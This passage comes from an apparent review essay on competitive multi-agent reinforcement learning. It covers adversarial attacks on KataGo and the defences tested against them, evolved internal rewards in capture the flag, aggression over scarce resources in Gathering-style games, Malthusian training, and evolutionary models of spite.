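Exploiters come closer to the first mark of an evolved competitor, which is looking for other agents' weaknesses and profiting from them. But their success is evidence only about tactics. A main exploiter loses what it has learned at every reset, and only the frozen winning strategy survives, so the league does little to build a general skill of finding weaknesses. A designer who let one exploiter keep learning against new kinds of agent would select much more strongly for that skill. Vinyals and colleagues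 had no reason to try this, and their tests could not reveal a motive that outlasted the game.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

One measure of robustness for an agent trained by self-play without exploiters is its exploitability, meaning its worst-case loss relative to equilibrium play. Nobody can compute this exactly for a game as large as Go, but an attacker that wins establishes a lower bound. Researchers had already found such attackers for simulated wrestlers and other humanoid figures, but the agents they beat played worse than people and may have lost simply because they lacked skill.

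Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) removed that doubt in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the network's weights. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes how the adversary trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo, much as a struggling main exploiter practises on old copies. Its task was even easier than a main exploiter's because its target never learned from losing.

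In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a group that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger until it can no longer save the group, and it loses a large part of the board. Go programs search through possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. KataGo needs only 64 visits for superhuman play, but it lost 97% of its games against the adversary even with 4,096. The attack could still win when KataGo used ten million.

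The adversary is otherwise a terrible player. Its success is an extreme case of cyclic strength, since it beats KataGo, KataGo beats every amateur, and amateurs easily beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and understood it generally enough to win convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The adversary itself had mostly learned how to beat KataGo.

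### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing this weakness in KataGo. The program's developer, David Wu, had begun the first in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions with dangerous rings. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The third replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suspected that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups.

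Each defended program then faced a newly trained or adapted attacker.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
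| Nine-round arms race | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | The same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After training on ring positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, and more search often helped. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of the work, reports that the attack with a 65% win rate won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But an attacker usually needed only a fraction of the defender's training. The separate ring attack on the arms-race program used less than 5% of its victim's computing power. The gift attack, which used 6%, exploited a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs because a rule forbids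 repeating positions.

The transformer result is the most relevant to self-play. A different kind of network had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider the training process a likely cause, though they cannot rule out a problem with deep learning in general. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, which share its blind spots. If none of them knows how to attack a ring, the agent never needs to defend one and can play millions of games without correcting the mistake.

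The failed arms race could be seen as a small league, with one main agent and one exploiter, but its adversaries varied less than AlphaStar's. Each round's adversary started from the previous one, and all of them attacked rings. Human players regard the variations as minor, yet KataGo's defences did not carry over smoothly from one to the next. AlphaStar's exploiters regularly started again from a network that could play many strategies. Tseng and colleagues think methods that maintain a varied population of strategies might find such attacks and train agents to resist them, but they did not test one. Doing so would take a lot of computing power, since finding the attacks in their arms race took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

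AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training progressed, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. But these exploiters had limited time and a changing target, whereas the Go attackers could work on a frozen program. A fair comparison would require a long attack on the finished AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues report none.

### Attacks and upgrades in 2026

The problem extends beyond Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in small poker games and other environments against an adversary that removes some of their possible actions. When the adversary chose which actions to remove, it did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the agents recover. Removing actions is a harsher test than a cunning opponent because it changes what the agent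 can do, but the results also suggest that more practice of the same kind does not produce robustness.

KataGo has moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is a gain in ordinary strength, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost to ring attacks even though it played at a top human level. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses the trouble Go programs still have with circular groups.

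Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo in July 2026 is not further proof of this weakness, though another event that summer does bear on it. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, won by two games to one. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported that he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. After a heavy defeat in the first game, Shin won the second by shrinking the open space early and guarding his lead. The Korean reporter 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that he won the deciding game by 11.5 points. These accounts describe excellent conventional play with a handicap rather than a trick.

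In August, Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described something closer to the ring attack. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said in a livestream that a person can beat the best programs by "playing dumb", with messy moves that the program follows until its position collapses. Ke traced the method to people who had set deliberately weak programs against strong ones, and said it works even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. A livestream remark is weaker evidence than recorded games, but it fits what Wang and colleagues found. If Ke is right, no single rating could describe the strength of a program that can win a game after giving the world's best player two stones but can also lose after receiving nine.

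## Capture the flag: a population that evolves its own rewards

In hide-and-seek, StarCraft and Go, the designers chose the reward and the agents learned from it. DeepMind's capture-the-flag experiment, which predates the StarCraft league, let the reward change as well. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019) describes agents that each learn from their own internal reward, moment to moment, while competition between agents decides which internal rewards survive. This experiment bears on motives more directly than the others described so far, because the rewards that evolved are numbers anyone can read.

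### The game and the population

The game is a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. Two teams of two play for five minutes, and each team has a base with a flag. To score a capture, a player touches the opposing team's flag, carries it home and touches its own flag, which must still be at the base. Players can also tag opponents with a laser-like gadget. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. The team with more captures wins.

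An agent sees a low-resolution version of a human player's screen and chooses one of 540 combinations of movements and actions 15 times a second. It has no separate channel for talking to its teammate. The map changes with every game, so an agent gains little by memorising a layout.

Thirty agents trained at the same time. For each game, the program picked one agent at random and then drew three others, favouring those of similar skill. It estimated skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and treated a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings. If p is the first agent's chance of beating another agent, the program drew that other agent with a probability proportional to

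exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 2σ²), where σ = 1/6.

An evenly matched agent has a weight of 1. An agent that the first agent beats two times in three has a weight of 0.61, and one it beats five times in six has a weight of 0.14. The three agents drawn this way filled the other places on the two teams, so an agent had to cope with unfamiliar partners as well as unfamiliar opponents. Each agent played about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play.

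### Two levels of learning

Agents that received a reward only for winning or losing learned nothing. A game contains 4,500 decisions, and it is hard to tell from the final result which of them helped. Discounting makes this worse. With γ at 0.99, a reward loses half its value with every 69 steps of delay (less than five seconds), so a win at the end of the game is worth almost nothing at the start.

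The agents therefore needed rewards during play. Jaderberg and colleagues built them from 13 events for which the game registers points. In the table, the sign shows whether an agent's reward for the event started positive or negative. The number in brackets is the standard Quake score, which some comparison agents used as their reward.

| Event | Done by the agent | Done by its teammate | Done by an opponent |
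|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing a flag | + (6) | + (5) | − (0) |
| Picking up a flag | + (1) | + (0) | − (0) |
| Returning a dropped flag to base | + (1) | + (0) | − (0) |
| Tagging a rival who carries a flag | + (2) | not counted | − (0), if the agent is the target |
| Tagging a rival without a flag | + (1) | not counted | − (0), if the agent is the target |

An agent's internal reward, w, assigns a number to each event. The numbers started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10. At the inner level, the agent uses reinforcement learning to find the policy π that maximises

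J_inner(π | w) = E[w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …],

where ρₜ stands for whatever event occurs at step t and E is the average over games. The outer level looks for the internal reward w and the training settings φ, such as the learning rate, that maximise

J_outer(w, φ) = P(the agent's team wins),

where the agent plays with the policy it has learned from w under those settings. Winning is not among the 13 events, so the agent never receives a reward for it.

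The outer level uses population-based training, which *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced. In capture the flag, the program periodically compared each agent with another. According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, an agent copied its rival's network, internal reward and settings if its own chance of winning was less than 70% of the rival's. Each inherited number then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. At least 1,000 games had to pass before the next such change, which gave the agent time to learn from its new reward.

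Suppose two agents differ only in their penalty for an enemy capture, 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The second agent learns to guard its base a little more. If guarding wins matches, the first agent eventually copies the second and the larger penalty spreads through the population. If guarding makes the team miss too many captures of its own, the larger penalty dies out. The designers therefore do not have to know in advance how heavily to weight defence.

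### How the rewards and the play changed

Early in training, the internal rewards put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture roughly doubled relative to the other rewards. A likely reason is that a clumsy agent rarely completes a capture, so picking up a flag is the first useful thing it can learn. Once every agent can fetch flags, matches depend more on stopping the other team.

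A doubling takes only four increases of 20%, which multiply a weight by 2.07. In a population of only thirty agents, a weight can also spread by luck if it belongs to an agent that is winning for some other reason. Jaderberg and colleagues plotted the course of only three of the 13 weights, so it is hard to judge how much of the change was due to chance.

To see how play changed, the researchers cut games into two-second pieces and used an algorithm to sort them into 32 kinds of behaviour. Early on, agents learned to camp in the enemy base and wait for the flag to reappear so that they could take it again. Midway through training they often followed a teammate, but later they mostly stopped. In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's plain-language account, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) attribute this decline to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. Towards the end,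 when the penalty for enemy captures had grown, agents again defended their home base more often.

The larger penalty probably encouraged the defending, though the timing alone doesn't prove it, because stronger opponents would have made defence more useful under any internal reward. A run with the penalty held at its starting value would have helped separate the two explanations, but the published comparisons do not include one.

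### Playing against people and with them

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in a tournament on maps new to both them and the agents. The organisers mixed people and agents at random, did not tell the players which were which, and did not let them talk. A pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of such games. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. The agents had never trained with people, so their teamwork did not depend on a familiar partner.

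The agents also reacted faster and aimed better than humans. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and responded to an opponent coming into view in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans. The agents still won more often than people did when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. The researchers later trained agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players won 21% of their games against them.

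Two professional games testers then tried to find weaknesses, much as an exploiter does in the StarCraft league. They could talk to each other, and they played the same two agents repeatedly. After twelve hours of practice on maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. On a single complicated map, they were winning consistently after six hours. They had worked out the agents' preferred routes, drawn the map for themselves, and coordinated their flag captures to avoid those routes. The 25% win rate on changing maps therefore understates how exploitable the agents were.

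### The parallel with evolved drives

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but an animal can't learn from how many it leaves, because that result comes too late. It learns from hunger, pain, pleasure and other signals that evolution has built in. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put this idea in reinforcement learning terms. They define the optimal reward as the one that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness across the environments it may be born into, whether or not that reward resembles fitness.

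In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 possible rewards and let agents learn from each. The best one penalised a hungry agent by 0.01 if it was not thirsty and by 0.05 if it was. Every reward that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst. The search had produced something like thirst, an aversion that helped the agent eat even though fitness did not depend directly on drinking. When the aversion was too strong, the agent spent its time drinking and ate too little.

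Capture the flag has the same structure, with match results in place of food. Selection acts on winning, and the agents learn from proxies for winning. The problem is harder because the rivals are changing too, so an internal reward that helps an agent beat beginners may not help it beat experts. This closely parallels, in the laboratory, how competition could have shaped animal drives.

The parallel is imperfect because an agent that copies a better one receives both its trained network and its internal reward, as if a child were born with its parent's memories. A mediocre reward can therefore survive because it comes with a good policy. In nature, and in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, each new learner has to learn from its inherited reward without its parent's training, which tests how useful that reward is.

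Rewarding an agent for an action also doesn't guarantee that the agent comes to value that action. By the end of training, an agent received more reward for tagging an opponent, whether or not that tag helped its team. This is closer to a competitive drive than anything in hide-and-seek, where locking up ramps never earned its own reward. But the reward is a signal that adjusts the network, which may have learned to tag only when tagging wins matches. An experimenter could test this by changing the rules so that tagging hurts the tagger's team and seeing whether the agents continue to tag.

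### How far the evolved rewards carry

Selection could only adjust the rewards for events that the designers had listed. An agent could come to receive more or less for tagging, but never a penalty, because changing a positive number by 20% never makes it negative. It also could not acquire a reward for anything missing from the list, such as staying out of sight. Because flags and tags exist only in this game, the internal reward does not apply to anything outside it.

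Nobody tested the agents outside capture the flag, but Jaderberg and colleagues tested them on fetch, a version without opponents that has the same kind of maps and flags. The full agents captured an average of 37 flags per match with no training on fetch, compared with 44 for agents trained only on fetch. Among simpler agents, all produced by population-based training, those with evolved rewards captured 23 flags and those with the standard Quake scores captured 14. Evolution may not explain all of this difference, since the evolved rewards also started with penalties and teammate events that the Quake scores lack. The test shows that the agents' skill at fetching flags did not depend on having rivals, but it can't show whether they had a lasting urge to tag, since fetch has no opponents to tag.

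A more recent experiment, without rivals, tested a reward produced by selection under conditions that were absent during selection. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for innate rewards that helped agents learn puzzles with keys and doors. The candidates rewarded generic events such as seeing a new view or picking something up. The chosen reward helped new agents on a puzzle that the search had never used, although they mastered it in only 4 of 20 runs. Metoyer then added an action that satisfied all the agent's innate needs at once, giving it their reward without effort. On a puzzle from the original search, the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, lower than for agents with no innate reward. Selection had favoured a useful proxy but gave no protection against a shortcut that was absent during the search. If the same holds for rewards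 evolved among rivals, they could make an agent perform much worse in a new setting, and not necessarily by making it more competitive.

### Later populations

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), the closest successor, applied the method to simulated football. It trained 32 agents in teams of two and selected them on match results. Their internal rewards covered goals scored, goals conceded, running towards the ball and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. The weight on running towards the ball soon fell, and agents that had all chased the ball began to spread out and make long passes. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero, then grew again late in training. The penalty for enemy captures in capture the flag showed a similar late rise, which makes it less likely that either was an accident. Liu and colleagues also found that strength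 among their teams was cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the reward that selection favours may depend on which rivals are present.

The criterion for selection matters at least as much as the presence of an opponent. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, showed this in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. An agent could be rewarded when the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, or behind its own, in any of eight combinations. Selection for winning kept only the reward for getting the ball past the opponent. Selection for long rallies kept that reward and one for keeping the ball between the paddles. Selection for losing kept no reward, since an agent that learns nothing loses anyway. This is a small demonstration, with only eight candidates, but the game and the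 opponent were the same each time.

Kanagawa and Doya (2025) removed the designer's criterion in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*. Their simulated prey and predators live on energy from food, reproduce when they have enough, and die when they run out or grow old. Each newborn inherits slightly altered rewards for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, but has to learn its behaviour from scratch. This prevents a poor reward from spreading just because it was inherited with a good policy.

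Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which resembles fear. In two of the five main runs, however, most prey evolved a positive one, together with a strongly positive reward for seeing other prey. In another run, two lineages with different rewards coexisted for millions of steps, one relying mainly on staying in groups and the other on escaping alone. Fear did not evolve in a world where the only danger was stationary pits, even though falling into one drained as much energy as ten items of food provided.

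The same kind of contest therefore produced solitary prey in some cases and sociable prey in others. When predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily, the prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger attraction to each other. A smaller food supply had little effect on fear but made the reward for seeing other prey more negative.

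## Taking resources and harming rivals

Two pressures, scarcity and relative payoff, can lead agents to harm one another. Scarcity, which made Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey less sociable, gives an agent a reason to harm rivals because it can collect more with them out of the way. Under relative payoff, an agent gains from a rival's loss even if it collects nothing extra. The two pressures often occur together, as in the race between robot cars for too few blocks, but they predict different behavior. Once there is plenty for everyone, only agents that harm others for relative payoff have a reason to continue.

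### Aggression and the supply of apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) studies scarcity in a game called Gathering. Two agents collect apples, each worth one point, and a collected apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a fixed time. Neither agent gains or loses points from the hits, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

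Suppose an agent can collect at most ten apples while a rival hit by its beam is out of the game, and that it misses two apples in the time it takes to aim. If only ten apples grow in that period, two players who share them get five each, so removing the rival gains the agent five apples and loses it two. If twenty grow, the agent can already collect its maximum of ten, so removing the rival only loses it two. The attack is also less worthwhile if the rival is away for less time.

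The trained agents followed this logic. Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed away, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each condition. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both players were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer or hit players stayed away longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed how often an agent fired, the rate almost always rose.

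To find out what kind of game the agents were playing, Leibo and colleagues treated agents from the mildest conditions as cooperators and agents from the harshest as defectors, then matched them in pairs. Let R be the average score when two cooperators meet and P the score when two defectors meet. In a mixed match, the defector scores T and the cooperator S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and there is at least one temptation to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering had both, which makes them prisoner's dilemmas. An aggressive agent gets the apples to itself when its rival is peaceful. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, unlike a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one.

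In these matches, agents trained in scarcity played under other conditions, which comes close to testing whether their aggression had become a disposition. But the published results report scores rather than how often the agents fired, so they don't show whether the agents kept shooting when apples were plentiful.

### Why larger networks were not always more aggressive

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set capture distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Larger bonuses for joint captures and a larger capture distance led to more joint hunting. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner before attacking.

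Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the games.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More aggression | More joint hunting |
| More weight on later rewards (higher γ) | More aggression | More lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less aggression | More joint hunting |

In the first row, a larger network made agents less cooperative in one game and more cooperative in the other, because it helped them with whichever behaviour was harder to learn. In the apple-collecting game, the harder behaviour was hitting the other player, a moving target that agents could mostly ignore while collecting apples. In Wolfpack, hunting alone was easy and coordinating with a partner was hard. The result is poor evidence that more capable agents are more aggressive in general, but it does suggest that weak agents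 may look peaceful because they cannot hit a moving target.

More patient agents were more aggressive in Gathering because an attack benefits the attacker only later, when it can collect apples the rival would have taken. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

The rate of attack can also depend on the opponent. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent that could switch away from its cooperative policy attempted about 60,000 attacks against a non-cooperative opponent, compared with 11,000 when such agents played each other. These counts alone don't show whether the agents were retaliating or competing for resources.

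### A stock that can run out

In Gathering, apples always grow back, no matter how many the agents collect. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents leave nearby, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four others are nearby, 5% if there are three or four, and 1% if there are one or two. If there are none, nothing grows there until the next episode. A single agent learned to harvest without exhausting its supply. Groups of twelve went through three phases.

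At first the agents moved at random and collected whatever apples they found. They had a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, but they soon stopped using it because it brought no benefit. After about 900 episodes, they harvested so efficiently that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode, which left all of them worse off. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

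From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered because the agents began to fight. They first learned to remove competitors when apples were very scarce, then did so even as apples became more plentiful. With several agents out of the game at any moment, fewer were harvesting, so the stock survived. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

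Fighting spread from scarcity to abundance because it still gave individual agents higher returns. Perolat and colleagues compared the returns of agents that used the beam with those of agents that did not, for every possible mixture of the two. Late in training, agents that used the beam always did better, so every agent had a reason to use it. The group as a whole would have done best with seven agents that never fired.

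Fighting also let agents take territory. When only one of the twelve could use the beam, it kept the others out of part of the map and harvested apples sustainably there, while they depleted the rest of the map. When all of them could fire, walls with a single entrance made it easier to hold a region and increased inequality. On one map with a richer region, the others never caught up with the first agent that learned to exclude them. Each agent's pursuit of its own score explains this behaviour, though it resembles the appetite for resources in the profile of an evolved competitor. Perolat and colleagues did not test whether an agent would guard apples it could not use.

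### When success brings more competitors

In these games, the designers decide how many agents compete. Malthusian reinforcement learning makes that number depend on success. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes lead to population growth, which uses up the gains. In the version by Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, agents belong to species whose members share a network, and they live on separate islands, each running its own copy of the game. A species sends a member to island i with probability

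μ(i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ),

where the weight wᵢ tends to rise when the species scores well on that island. A further term keeps some members on less successful islands. The total number of agents stays fixed, so growth on one island is really migration from the others. A policy that works well while an island is nearly empty soon has to work in a crowd.

The researchers tested this in Clamity, a game about clams. A young clam can swim until it chooses to settle, and then it stays in place and filters food. Settling immediately earns a steady reward, while swimming to a distant patch of nutrients earns more. An agent trained alone settles at once, since it loses food with every step of swimming and can't see the patches from where it starts. Adding a reward for curiosity did not reliably help. In a crowd, clams whose shells touch stop feeding, so they have to spread out, and some find the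 patches. Agents trained this way swam to the patches even when tested alone. Agents trained in a fixed crowd of 32 found the patches less consistently and later forgot how to find them.

In the second game, Allelopathy, agents eat two types of shrub that suppress each other's growth, so an agent that specialises in one type helps those that eat the other. Eating the same type repeatedly earns increasing rewards, and switching types resets them. When four species trained together, competition for space led them to specialise in different shrubs. They earned more per head than a single species did, because a single network had to learn both roles and when to use each.

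Neither game gives agents a beam to attack each other with. Leibo and colleagues let agents facing a crowd move away or change their diet, and they did. Scarcity puts pressure on agents to find more resources, and whether that leads to violence depends on what else they can do. Being able to attack each other doesn't necessarily make agents more inventive, either. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), allowing attacks reduced the number of achievements agents reached. The agents also stayed further apart, which may partly explain the reduction.

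### The arithmetic of spite

Scarcity can make harming a rival worthwhile, but only if the agent doing the harm ends up with more than it would have had otherwise. The biologist W. D. Hamilton asked in 1970 whether an animal would ever harm itself to harm another more. Such behavior is the usual informal definition of spite, and an agent can gain from it when it is rewarded for its payoff relative to a rival's.

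Suppose an act costs its doer 1 point and one rival 3 points. An agent that learns from its own score loses 1 and should avoid the act. If the reward is the difference between two players' scores, the agent gains −1 − (−3) = 2. With more players, the result depends on how many rivals share the comparison. Let N be the total number of players, and let each agent's reward be its own score minus the average score of its N − 1 rivals. The act lowers that average by 3/(N − 1), so the agent's reward changes by

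−1 + 3/(N − 1).

| Players | Change in own score | Change in rivals' average | Change in relative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 30 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.90 |

Under relative payoff, an agent that loses 1 to make a single rival lose 3 benefits only when there are fewer than four players. In general, if the agent loses c and the rival loses h, the agent benefits when the number of players, N, is less than 1 + h/c. Agents in a large group therefore have little incentive to harm one rival if they also lose by it, but they can still benefit from harming all their rivals at once. If the agent loses 1 and every rival loses 3, the rivals' average falls by 3 and the agent gains 2 relative to them, however many players there are. An agent could therefore benefit from burning a shared store of food even in a population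 of thousands.

### Small populations

Selection can favor agents with higher relative payoffs even when the designer does not include relative payoff in the reward. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) adapts a standard concept from evolutionary biology, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which resists invasion by a rare mutant. The standard version assumes an infinite population, where one mutant's effect on the average payoff is too small to matter. In a finite population, a mutant can also succeed by lowering its competitors' payoffs. Schaffer found that stable strategies in finite populations are spiteful, and more so the smaller the population.

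Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, writes the criterion out for a population of N players in separate games of n players each. A mutant invades if its payoff is greater than

[(n − 1) × (payoff of others in its game) + (N − n) × (payoff of players elsewhere)] / (N − 1).

With n = 2, the mutant can harm only one of the N − 1 other players, which gives the 3/(N − 1) in the example above. The pressure towards spite is strongest when everyone plays in the same game. It disappears when there are very many games, and the stable strategy is then the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

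Ireland applies this to firms that choose how much to produce. A firm that increases its output lowers the market price, which hurts its rivals as well as itself. Suppose each market has four firms, and a price rise of 1% reduces demand by 1%. Firms that care only about their own profit keep a margin of 25% of the price. Selection reduces this margin to about 14% when there are two such markets, with eight firms in total, and to zero when there is only one. The firms harm one another, but their customers pay less, so spite towards rivals is not always bad for outsiders.

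A mutant can even spread while making a loss. In one of Ireland's examples, the mutant loses 1 and its direct opponent loses 10, while two players in another game earn 2 each. The other three players average −2, so the mutant does better than their average. Ireland doubts that the profitable players would copy a firm that was going bankrupt, and considers a stricter criterion, which requires a mutant to survive before it can spread. An AI training program doesn't have to include this check. If it ranks agents by relative payoff, an agent that loses less than its rivals counts as a success.

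Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's criterion to small groups of countries choosing between a peaceful division of resources and a fight. Countries with the evolved preferences rejected some divisions they would have accepted at the Nash equilibrium. A country that cares about its position relative to its neighbours may fight even when accepting the offer would leave it better off.

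### Selection between pairs

Spite can also spread in a very large population if survival depends on individual contests. The usual model of selection is the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, and aᵢⱼ is the payoff to strategy i against strategy j, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Σⱼ xⱼaᵢⱼ − average payoff in the population).

A strategy grows if it does better than the population average. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, instead let the players in each contest compare their payoffs directly, with the loser tending to switch to the winner's strategy:

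dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ).

In the earlier example, a harmful act takes 1 point from the player who performs it and 3 from the opponent. Suppose a share x of players perform it. Under the usual equation, all players meet harmful opponents equally often, but only harmful players lose the extra point. Their share changes at the rate −x(1 − x), so they die out. Under the modified equation, a harmful player's 2-point lead over a peaceful opponent counts, and the rate becomes +2x(1 − x). Harmful players then take over, even in an infinite population. By the end, both players in every contest lose 4 points, whereas two peaceful players would lose none.

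Morgan and Steiglitz used the Hawk–Dove game as their example. Two doves share a prize, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight at a cost. The researchers replaced a player's own payoff, aᵢⱼ, in the usual equation with aᵢⱼ − αaⱼᵢ, where α runs from 0 (own payoff only) to 1 (the full difference between the two players' payoffs). They simulated 1,000 players with a prize worth 0.4 and a fighting cost of 0.6. The number of hawks settled at 667 when α was 0, at 815 when it was 0.1, and at 1,000 when it was 0.2 or 0.4, so a fairly small weight on the rival's loss was enough to eliminate the doves. The average payoff was about 0.07 when α was 0 and −0.1 once every player was a hawk.

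Selection can also favour less spite. In *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, Karev (2024) let populations with different values of α compete. The least spiteful population won in one prisoner's dilemma, and the most spiteful won in another. The difference seems to come from the sign of the payoffs. Two defectors score 1 each in the first game, so subtracting part of a rival's score lowers an agent's fitness. In the second they score −2 each, so subtracting it raises fitness. The result may therefore depend on where the modeller sets the zero point of the payoff scale.

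A large population does not always protect against spite. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) models players who divide money and may treat their own type better than others. Once this prejudice passed a threshold, spiteful strategies suddenly became dominant, and the jump was more pronounced in larger populations.

Some biologists object to calling any of this spite. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie argue that indiscriminate harm is selfish because it reduces competition, which helps more of the harmer's offspring survive. In their models, spiteful harm, which leaves the harmer with fewer surviving offspring, evolves only when animals can direct it at less closely related individuals. The dispute is partly about what to count as the payoff. In the example above, the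 harmful act loses a point in the game but gains two in the quantity that decides survival. Likewise, an agent selected on relative payoff would give up points without giving up any of the reward that shaped it.

### Which kinds of training reward spite

Win-or-lose matches between two sides, as in StarCraft or Go, are zero-sum and so fit the relative-payoff model exactly. An agent gains from anything that hurts its opponent's chances more than its own. In chess, for example, a player might give up a pawn, conventionally worth 1 point, to capture a bishop, worth 3. Nobody calls this spite, because material matters only for its effect on the final result. In such games, harming the opponent and pursuing one's own interests are the same thing. If an agent is trained only on these games, its play in them cannot show whether it has learned to harm its opponent or to pursue its own interests.

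The model does not fit training on absolute scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without self-play, compares an action with the other actions the same agent could have taken, and does not count other agents' points. In Gathering, an agent that gives up 1 apple to deprive its rival of 3 is worse off unless it gets some of those apples itself.

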